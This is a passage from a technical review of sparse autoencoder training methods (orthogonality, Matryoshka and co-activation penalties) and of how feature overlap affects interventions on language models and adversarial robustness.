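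A unique latent may not represent a real feature. The cutoff of 0.2 is well above the random baseline of 0.09, so meaningless directions could easily count as unique.

Latents that never fire may be part of the explanation. The reconstruction loss barely trains them, but the orthogonality penalty still pushes them away from their neighbours. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.6% of latents never fired in its own OrtSAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. If a similar share of the original OrtSAE's latents never fired, and the 9% includes them, they could make up as much as half of it.

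The comparison also needs a baseline for variation between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Their criterion for a shared feature differs from the 0.2 cutoff, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Two BatchTopK SAEs with different starting weights would be a better baseline for judging how many of OrtSAE's unique latents are due to the penalty.

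### Repeating the experiment

Jin and colleagues repeated the main comparison from the OrtSAE paper when they used OrtSAE as a baseline for a different training penalty. They trained each type of SAE five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 |
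| Absorption | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.930 ± 0.008 |

Absorption again fell by 57%, much more than it varied between runs. In single runs on other models, layers and training texts, the reduction ranged from 33% on Llama-3-8B to 68% on layer 20 of Gemma. On Qwen3-8B, absorption was already below 1% with BatchTopK, which left little to improve. Interpretability scores were again equal.

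Jin and colleagues label the first row "composition". Under that definition, OrtSAE's improvement is simply a decrease in the quantity that its training penalizes.

They also criticize OrtSAE for treating absorption only indirectly. The penalty acts on decoder directions, not on which latents fire. The directions do affect firing, because if the "elephant" latent's direction contains none of "starts with E", the SAE needs the general latent to reconstruct the word accurately. But the penalty is weak when the overlap is small. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction would contribute only 0.014 to the average, compared with 0.5 for a cosine of 0.71. And if the "short" latent has a closer neighbour in its chunk, such as a latent for a similar word, its overlap with the general latent adds nothing to its own term in the penalty.

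Jin and colleagues argue that a penalty of the same strength for every latent can push a rare or newly developing latent away from a useful direction before it has settled. This could explain the higher share of latents that never fire.

Other orthogonality penalties have instead reduced the number of unused latents. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026), which uses SAEs to help merge several specialized models into one, found that removing its orthogonality penalty improved reconstruction but raised the share of latents that never fired from 0.05% to 1.5%. Muchane and colleagues penalized overlap between the encoder direction of one general latent and the decoder direction of another, and also found that far fewer latents went unused. Whether such a penalty increases or reduces the number of unused latents thus seems to depend on its form and on the rest of the training method.

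### Matryoshka SAEs reduce overlap without the penalty

Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained without a penalty on cosine similarity, had less absorption than OrtSAE in every comparison above except the one on Qwen3-8B, where the two were almost equal. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used five nested groups containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the five groups.

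The "elephant" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with E" is in the inner group, the "elephant" latent is outside it, and the activation vector is f₁ + f₂, as before.

| | Error of the inner group | Error of the full SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 |

In the correct solution, the inner group reconstructs f₁ and misses only f₂. With absorption, the general latent stays off and the inner group misses both. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every "elephant", which can outweigh the benefit of having one fewer active latent. Once the general latent fires, the later latent has only f₂ left to add, so the two directions end up orthogonal without training forcing them apart.

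This explanation assumes that general features end up in the inner groups. *HiPACE* (2026) examines this assumption in a simplified model whose smallest group has a single latent, and finds that reconstruction alone does not guarantee that this latent will learn the general feature. Guaranteeing this requires a further condition on the data or on how training proceeds.

Bussmann and colleagues found the expected behaviour in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

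On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, absorption was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues report that the nested groups made training about 50% slower, but Korznikov and colleagues measured a 15% increase in training time in their setup.

Comparing OrtSAE with the Matryoshka SAE helps separate the effects of orthogonality from those of fixing absorption. In both tables of results for Gemma, OrtSAE has the lower nearest-neighbour cosine, but the Matryoshka SAE has less than half as much absorption. Reducing cosine similarity lowers absorption, but it is not the most effective method, and a more orthogonal dictionary does not necessarily have more reliable general latents.

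Matryoshka SAEs have low absorption, but they are still prone to hedging, and tests on synthetic data have given conflicting results about how well they recover features. They did best in the test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* they recovered only 7–9% of 3,200 features when some features were much rarer than others. BatchTopK SAEs did equally badly in that test, while a plain TopK SAE recovered 43%.

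Differences in the data may explain the disagreement. Most features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test belonged to hierarchies, which nested groups are designed to capture. The features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* were independent, so there were no general features for the inner groups to protect.

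## Penalties on co-activation and on shared structure

OrtSAE's penalty does not depend on whether two latents fire together. It also compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour, so it can miss content that a latent shares in small amounts with many others. Other training methods target co-activation or shared structure more directly.

### The phi coefficient

Two common latents will often fire on the same token by chance. The phi coefficient (φ) measures how far their co-activation departs from that chance level. It ignores activation strength and counts only whether each latent fires. If latent i fires on Nᵢ of n tokens, latent j fires on Nⱼ, and both fire on Nᵢⱼ, then

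φ = (n Nᵢⱼ − Nᵢ Nⱼ) / √(Nᵢ (n − Nᵢ) Nⱼ (n − Nⱼ)).

This is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens. They would be expected to fire together on one token by chance, which gives φ = 0. If they fire together on ten, φ = (100,000 − 10,000) / 990,000 = 0.09. The table shows how absorption changes φ, again with 10,000 tokens.

| Pair | Tokens on which each fires | Shared tokens | φ |
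|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with E" and "elephant", correct solution | 100 and 10 | 10 | 0.31 |
| "Starts with E" and "elephant", absorption | 90 and 10 | 0 | −0.003 |

A lower φ therefore isn't always better. Some features have to be active together, and absorption removes nearly all of their correlation by leaving the general latent inactive on inputs where it should be active.

### Training against a meta-SAE

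*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses φ to evaluate a method for preventing latents from blending several concepts. Korznikov and colleagues measured composition by training a meta-SAE on a finished SAE. Levinson instead trains both SAEs together and penalizes the main SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct.

For GPT-2 large, an older language model, the main SAE had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. The meta-SAE had 1,800 latents and used an average of eight for each decoder direction. Training repeats this cycle:

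1. The main SAE trains for ten steps on the model's activations, while the meta-SAE stays fixed.
2. During these steps, each latent incurs a penalty of exp(−e/σ²), where e is the squared distance between its decoder direction and the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The loss includes the average penalty, multiplied by a strength λ.
3. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps on the new decoder directions.

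With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, the penalty is 0.90 for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs with an error of 0.1, and 0.37 for one that it fails to reconstruct at all. Each update to the main SAE moves a direction away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE then adapts.

The meta-SAE penalty can detect sharing to which a pairwise penalty gives little weight. Suppose a direction is an equal mixture of four orthogonal ones. Its cosine with each is 0.5, so it would contribute only 0.5² = 0.25 to OrtSAE's average. If the meta-SAE has learned the four components, it can reconstruct the mixture exactly, and the meta-SAE penalty takes its maximum value of 1.

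This penalty, like OrtSAE's, depends only on decoder directions. It affects co-activation only indirectly, so φ is a more independent check on it than a geometric measure would be.

### Results on GPT-2 large

Levinson trained nine versions on 100 million tokens each and measured φ for all 210 million pairs of latents on 35 million new tokens. The table gives the changes in mean absolute φ and in squared reconstruction error, relative to an SAE trained alone.

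| Penalty strength | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | φ −1.9%, error +2.0% | φ −3.8%, error +3.5% | φ −3.5%, error +1.8% |
| λ = 0.3 | φ −1.5%, error +5.5% | φ −7.5%, error +9.3% | φ −4.4%, error +5.7% |
| λ = 1 | φ +3.8%, error +13.1% | φ +2.8%, error +19.6% | φ +2.6%, error +13.5% |

Levinson selected the version with the 7.5% reduction. Replacing the model's activations with that version's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

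The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. The SAE used for comparison had a mean absolute φ of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained alone averaged 0.00215 and differed from one another by about 0.00001. Relative to the average of those four, the selected version reduces co-activation by about 2%, and all the other versions increase it. Control runs with λ set to zero showed no systematic difference from the original baseline, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

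The measure also gives independent latents a better score than mutually exclusive ones. At an L0 of 64, an average latent fires on one token in 320. Two such latents that never fired together would have a φ of −0.0031, which is larger in absolute value than the baseline's mean. A dictionary could therefore score worse if more pairs of its latents never fired together.

Interpretability improved slightly. In Levinson's test, one language model describes each latent, and a judge model uses the description to tell a real activating passage from one in which random tokens replace the most strongly activating ones. A score of 1 means the judge is always right, 0 is chance, and −1 means it is always wrong. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or from 61.5% to 62.4% correct.

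Levinson also matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other SAE. The jointly trained latent scored higher in 51.6% of the 20,456 pairs. The average difference is highly statistically significant because there are so many pairs. But that calculation treats the latents as the sample, and the scores come from only one SAE of each kind, so it does not show how much the average would vary between training runs.

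### How forcing directions apart can increase co-activation

At the strongest penalty, φ rose by about 3% and reconstruction was at its worst. These results contradict Levinson's claim that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty. Levinson also gives a better explanation, which is that a strong penalty separates directions even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data.

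Forcing decoder directions to be orthogonal can increase co-activation. Suppose two features never occur together and their directions have a cosine of 0.9. An SAE with a latent for each needs only one active latent per input. If the two decoder directions must instead be orthogonal, and are placed symmetrically around the original pair, each feature has a cosine of 0.85 with one latent and 0.53 with the other. Both latents then have to fire to reconstruct either feature exactly, even though the features never occur together.

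If the SAE activates only the better latent, it loses 28% of the squared length instead. The separation therefore requires more active latents or leaves a larger error. In Levinson's SAEs, the average number of active latents was fixed, so a feature that used two left fewer for everything else.

A rise in φ can also come from an improvement. For example, splitting a "red square" latent into "red" and "square" produces two latents that fire together on every red square. Here, the combination of higher φ and much worse reconstruction suggests a problem.

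### A split latent, and Gemma 2 9B

Levinson looked for latents that the penalty had divided. In the SAE trained alone, one latent fires on the word "too" in both of its senses, as in "too hot" and "me too". The jointly trained SAE has a separate latent for each sense.

The division seems incomplete. The original latent has a φ of 0.71 with the "too hot" latent and 0.80 with the "me too" latent. If a variable has correlations a and b with two others, the correlation between those two must be at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which is 0.14 here. The two new latents therefore fire together far more often than chance predicts, although they may still differ in how strongly they respond to each sense. They are also no easier to describe, scoring 0.681 and 0.174 compared with 0.727 for the original.

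Levinson also applied the method to the larger Gemma 2 9B, using 65,536 latents and 75 million training tokens. These SAEs had not fully converged, and the changes in φ were small and inconsistent except at the strongest penalty, where φ again clearly increased. The settings that had worked best on GPT-2 large raised the interpretability score by 8.6%. None of the other five settings produced a clear gain, and each score came from only about 1,000 latents, so the result is inconclusive.

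### Penalizing correlated activations

A more direct approach is to put the correlations between activations into the loss. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, does this in a network with no decoder and no reconstruction loss. Its loss has three terms:

- A competition term requires at least one unit to match each input well.
- A variance term prevents any unit from giving the same output on every input.
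- A decorrelation term adds up the squared correlations between all pairs of units.

Oursland trained 64 units on the MNIST digits. With only the competition term, every unit stopped responding to differences between inputs. Adding the variance term kept them all in use but left many nearly identical, with squared correlations totalling 1,875. The decorrelation term reduced that total to 29, and the correlation between a typical pair of units from about 0.68 to 0.08.

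A linear classifier using these units' outputs recognized 93.4% of the digits, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE and about 92% for raw pixels. The units' weights looked like whole digits, while the SAE's encoder weights looked mostly like noise. The new network's reconstructions were much worse, with a squared error of 0.143 against the SAE's 0.026, although no part of it was trained to reconstruct. The two networks differ in almost every part of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation.

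Oursland did not test the method on language models, where it would face harder conditions. The experiment had 64 units for 784 pixels, so it involved no superposition. When latents outnumber dimensions, their readings cannot all be uncorrelated before a threshold is applied, for the same reason that their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Co-activation is also difficult to estimate during training. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 70 active per token, an average pair fires together about once every 430 batches of 2,048 tokens.

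Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had earlier applied a decorrelation penalty directly to language models, without an SAE. They added the penalty while training Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it improved the models' behaviour on several tests. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, for example, the share of acceptable responses to toxic prompts rose from 44% to 56%.

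Whether the penalty decorrelated features is doubtful, because the measure Yan and colleagues describe compares inputs, not features. It is one minus the cosine similarity between activations from different inputs. Two inputs with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are fully decorrelated by this measure, yet the first two neurons always fire together. The evidence on interpretability consists of lists of the tokens most associated with prominent neurons, with no matching lists for a model trained without the penalty.

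### Penalizing aligned latents by how active they are

*C²R*, the method for which Jin and colleagues used OrtSAE as a baseline, comes closest to a co-activation penalty on language-model SAEs. They describe it as "penalizing the co-activation of directionally similar latents". For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

cos(i, j)² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents and ignoring negative cosines. Here ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch of tokens.

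Despite the description, the formula does not depend on whether the two latents fire together. If each fires once at strength 1, the bracket equals 2 whether they fire on the same token or on different ones. A true co-activation penalty would multiply the two latents' activations on each token, as Costa and Tolooshams's effective interference does.

The sum of norms discourages spreading one feature over several latents. A latent that fires at 1 on 100 tokens has a norm of 10. If two latents each fire at 1 on a different half of those tokens, their norms add up to 14.1.

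The penalty also discourages absorption. Suppose that 100 tokens start with E and ten of them are "elephant". In the correct solution, the norms of the two latents are 10 and 3.2, a total of 13.2. With absorption they are 9.5 and 4.5, a total of 14.0. The squared cosine also favours the correct solution, since it is 0 there and 0.5 with absorption. The penalty therefore favours the correct solution, even though it has more co-activation because both latents fire on "elephant".

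In Jin and colleagues' five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, absorption was 0.066 with this penalty and 0.082 with OrtSAE, a difference within the margin of error. In a single run on Llama-3-8B, the difference was larger, with absorption at 0.041 with the penalty and 0.098 with OrtSAE. Interpretability scores on Gemma were again unchanged.

The squared cosine is essential to the penalty. When Jin and colleagues removed it, so that the penalty depended only on activations, a measure of how well reconstruction preserved the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844, and the average cosine between nearest neighbours rose from 0.10 to 0.43. The interpretability score nevertheless increased from 0.924 to 0.987, which is another reason not to rely on such scores alone.

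*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why separating concepts can make reconstruction worse. An SAE limited to a few active latents can reduce its error by merging concepts that often occur together, which it can't do if each concept has its own latent.

### Changing the training text or the encoder

One can alter the text that produces the correlations instead of adding a penalty. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of tokens with "..." before running the language model and trained Matryoshka SAEs on the resulting activations.

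Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured absorption with a score where higher is better. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the score from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, masking lowered the score slightly at an L0 of 80 or 160. Masking can weaken associations between a word and its context, but it cannot separate "elephant" from its first letter, since hiding the word hides both. It is therefore unclear why masking should reduce absorption in such cases. They did not run an automated interpretability test.

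Another option is to make overlapping latents compete while the SAE infers which ones should be active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on. When one latent accounts for part of the activation vector, the evidence for latents that overlap with it falls. Orthogonal latents do not compete, so they can be active together. This is close to what the co-activation constraint requires, without a penalty on angles or correlations.

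On synthetic data, the method's advantage over one-step encoders grew as superposition increased. Matching pursuit, by contrast, had recovered features less well as they overlapped more. On Gemma 2 2B, the new method was better than the other SAEs tested at detecting concepts with a single latent and at changing one attribute of an answer without affecting others. It also kept improving up to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off. Vafaii and colleagues changed both how the dictionary learns and how latents compete, so the gains on Gemma can't be credited to competition alone.

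### A strict ban on co-activation

No published study appears to have examined a strict ban on co-activation in a trained language model, whether for all features or only for those with overlapping directions. The nearest example is the SAE by Muchane and colleagues, which allows only one of the specific latents under each general latent to be active at a time.

In some much older networks, units did exclude one another, each suppressing the others until only one remained active for each stimulus. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025) traces these networks to work by Grossberg in 1976 and Rumelhart in 1985. In 1990 Földiák pointed out that such codes are limited in both capacity and generalization. With 65,536 units and only one active, a network can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs, and the unit for "red square" has nothing in common with the unit for "red circle". Földiák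 instead let the suppression change with experience, growing between units that were often active together. A later network of this kind, trained on natural images, learned to detect edges.

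## What each constraint guarantees under interventions and adversarial inputs

Directions that satisfy the orthogonality constraint satisfy it on every input, but the co-activation constraint can fail when someone edits a feature inside the model or supplies an unusual input.

Suppose the directions for "corgi" and "greyhound" have a cosine of 0.6 and no text activates both. A researcher adds the "greyhound" direction at strength 5 to the model's activations on a text about a corgi. Both features are now active, and the reading for "corgi" is 0.6 × 5 = 3 too high. If no cosine exceeded 0.05, the error would be at most 0.25, whatever the text was about.

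A threshold may not help either. On ordinary text, it only has to exceed the largest false reading that natural activations cause. But researchers often add features at far above their natural strength, and the false readings grow in proportion, so they can exceed the threshold.

Even with nearly orthogonal directions, an edit or input that activates many features at once can still cause large errors.

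### A bound on unintended effects

Miller and colleagues derive a bound on how far an edit's actual effect can differ from its ideal effect. The ideal output depends directly on the true feature activations, while the actual output depends on plain inner-product readings of the activation vector, which include interference. In both cases, a matrix A converts these numbers into a score for each possible output, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

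The edit adds δ to the activation of one feature. The mismatch is the squared distance between the ideal and actual lists of probabilities after the edit. For m features with directions of length one, averaging over inputs and over the choice of edited feature gives

average mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² × (B + δ²(m − 1)μ).

- ‖A‖ is the most by which A can lengthen any vector, so it measures how sensitive the output scores are.
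- B is the interference that was there before the edit, squared, summed over all m readings and averaged over inputs.
- μ is the mean coherence, which here means the average squared cosine over all pairs of features.
- δ²(m − 1)μ is the average total of the squared errors that the edit adds to the other readings.

The proof starts with the reading of feature i, which after an edit to feature j is off by its old interference plus δ cos(i, j). The square of a sum of two errors is at most twice the sum of their squares. The matrix then multiplies the combined error by at most ‖A‖, and the softmax at least halves it.

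If we also assume that k randomly chosen features are active, with independent activations that have mean zero and variance σ², the whole bound is proportional to the mean coherence μ, with B = kσ²(m − 1)μ. But real features do not occur in random combinations, and SAE activations usually cannot be negative.

Only B depends on the data. The edit term does not depend on how often features co-activate, so two features that never occur together count as much as two that always do. Banning co-activation would not eliminate B either, because B includes false readings of absent features.

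The bound is too loose to guarantee much about a large dictionary. By the average form of the Welch bound, (m − 1)μ is at least 27.4 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only when ‖A‖δ is below about 0.38. Such an edit changes the output scores by at most 0.38 in total, usually too little to change the word a model chooses.

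The mean coherence also gives little weight to close neighbours. For random directions, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to about 28. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.81 to that sum, although it may cause the most noticeable side effect. The theorem gives a reason to expect less overlap to help, but experiments are needed to test this.

### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

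Miller and colleagues started from an existing TopK SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. It had 65,536 latents, and they allowed 20 to be active per token. They fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems with a penalty on the squared inner products between decoder directions. To save computation, they compared only 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each training step. They used penalty strengths of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

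They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned parts of the model around it, whereas OrtSAE leaves the language model unchanged. Because of this fine-tuning, the results show what happens when a model adapts to nearly orthogonal directions, not whether its original features were nearly orthogonal. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, did not differ significantly between penalty strengths.

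For the main test, they found 12 latents that each stood for a male first name and chose 30 problems about a man or boy. Whenever the latent for the original name fired, they set it to zero and activated another name's latent at a strength of 200. They tested every ordered pair of names on every problem, for a total of 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests.

The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The original name almost always disappeared in both cases, and mathematical accuracy did not change significantly. Each penalty strength had only one fine-tuned model, so the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

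A higher success rate does not by itself mean fewer side effects. Miller and colleagues measured side effects in two ways. Text overlap is the share of the original answer's tokens that also appear, in the same order, in the answer after the edit. Latent shift measures how much the edit changed which latents the model used while writing, calculated as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of latent use before and after the edit. A clean edit should have high overlap and low shift.

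| Test | Measure | No penalty | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Text overlap | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Names | Latent shift | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Animals | Text overlap | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Animals | Latent shift | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Locations | Text overlap | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
| Locations | Latent shift | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

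For names, the two weaker penalties made both measures worse than no penalty, even though the new name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty. The strongest penalty improved both measures only slightly, and its confidence interval for text overlap intersects the one for no penalty. The clearest gain in text overlap was for animals.

The success rate rose much less outside the name test. The new animal appeared in 90.6% of answers without a penalty and 93.4% at the strongest penalty. For locations, the rate fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, perhaps because an answer can often leave out where a problem takes place. Mathematical accuracy on the animal problems rose from 62.8% to 72.5%.

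In another example, the researchers replaced "Mike" with a latent that fires on words such as "aquarium". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the problem. Later layers evidently adapted the inserted content to a context that required a person.

Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller SAE placed three quarters of the way through the model, gave similar results on 180 examples. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties were better at removing the old one. Accuracy seemed somewhat lower at those strengths, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

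Miller and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. They inserted SAEs only in the middle or later part of each model, and the names they changed don't affect the answers to the arithmetic problems. The tests therefore don't show whether editing a feature that the calculation depends on, such as a quantity, would correctly change the answer without changing anything else.

### Overlap can make steering easier

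Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the multiple had to be to raise a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller multiples. The rank correlation between the required multiple and a latent's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours was −0.29 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

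Khan and colleagues attribute the ease of steering crowded latents to the fact that a push along one direction also pushes its neighbours, some of which promote the same behaviour. This doesn't conflict with the name experiment. Neighbours can help with a broad behaviour such as refusal, but to insert "Paul" instead of "David", an edit has to affect one name and not the others. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so a crowded latent may have been easy to steer because its effect was not isolated.

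Co-activation added no predictive information after accounting for how rarely each latent fires. This test is weak because the co-activation estimates came from only 99 prompts, on which many of the latents never fired.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how consistent a latent's effect was across contexts and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect, for 300 latents in each of four models. Statistics collected before steering predicted both to some extent, but the best predictor varied. In GPT-2 small, it was the crowding of decoder directions. In Pythia-70M, the best predictor of disturbance to other latents was the latent's direct effect on the output scores, and in Gemma 2 2B, encoder geometry mattered most. Decoder overlap is therefore only one cause of side effects, and reducing it may help some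 models more than others.

### How adversarial inputs exploit overlap

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often imperceptible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Ordinary training reduces the average interference on natural inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs where interference is worst. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how small changes to many features that overlap with the same target can together exceed a threshold that removes ordinary interference.

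Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a later version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used a small network whose feature directions they could read from its weights. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most. It first had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the class directions overlapped. Because a simple sum determines the correct class, the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer.

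The theory predicts that the best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to its direction's overlap with the difference between two class directions. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random changes.

Two control experiments tested whether overlap was the cause. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

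The experiment also shows how an attack can get around the co-activation constraint. As in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the classes that overlapped in the network were those whose evidence seldom appeared together in the training data. Natural inputs rarely reveal that overlap, but an attack can do so by activating those classes at the same time.

Stronger correlations in the data also made separately trained networks more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often. An attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time when the evidence was uncorrelated, 33% when it was correlated in pairs and 98% when a single cyclic pattern connected all the classes.

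### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps between class directions again predicted which other classes an attack would affect. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. With 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100 dimensions.

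But the classifiers with less overlap were hardly more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 58% to 89%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Less overlap in the last layer changed the form of the attacks without preventing them, perhaps because the attacks exploited weaknesses in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

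Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to study ResNet18, an image classifier. Images altered by a strong, repeated attack activated an average of 351 latents in the last stage, compared with 126 for the original images. A weaker single-step attack raised the number by only 2%. If the larger increase reflects real features, it matters even for nearly orthogonal directions, because the largest possible interference is proportional to the number of active features. However, the SAEs were not trained on attacked images, so some of the extra latents may be SAE errors.

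### Robust training and superposition

Adversarial training, the usual defence, includes attacked inputs in the training data. If attacks exploit overlap between feature directions, adversarial training should reduce that overlap. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, which had 100 features in 20 dimensions. In one comparison, average overlap was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in an adversarially trained one. Vulnerability also dipped when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of directions matters as well as the amount of superposition.

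The evidence for ResNet18 is less direct. SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the models could affect reconstruction, and nobody has ruled these out.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that adversarial training makes a network represent fewer features. It uses the same toy model with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. An ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

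The design makes this result likely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 0.9 or more for these data. That is over four times the largest value of a weak feature, so an attack could easily erase or imitate one. The experiment shows that dropping fragile features can reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that large networks become robust in this way.

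Adversarial training can either increase or decrease the number of features a network uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimated this number from how evenly activation was spread over an SAE's latents. In small image classifiers, adversarial training raised it by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold.

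These results need not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and so may have had little spare capacity. Bereska and colleagues' measure also ignores the angles between feature directions. A network could use more features and still have less overlap between the directions that an attack can activate together.

### Cleaner interventions or more interpretable features

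This evidence is mainly about interventions and robustness, not whether features are easier to understand. Miller and colleagues did test interpretability by having a language model match descriptions of latents to text, as in the OrtSAE test, here by picking one of five snippets. The model was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. The latents they report also kept their meaning at every strength, so the penalty changed the angles between existing features and did not reveal new ones.

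The edits in the intervention results might also be cleaner because the SAE used fewer latents. At the strongest penalty, it used only about two thirds as many as it did without a penalty, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this reduction from that of orthogonality.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared SAEs of several types across several model sizes and found a gap between their interpretability and their usefulness for steering, so a gain in one does not establish a gain in the other.

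In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features. Less superposition would be a natural explanation for why adversarially trained image models often seem more interpretable, but they point out that the number of features should then always fall. They did not measure interpretability, so the benefit may be confined to networks that lose features.
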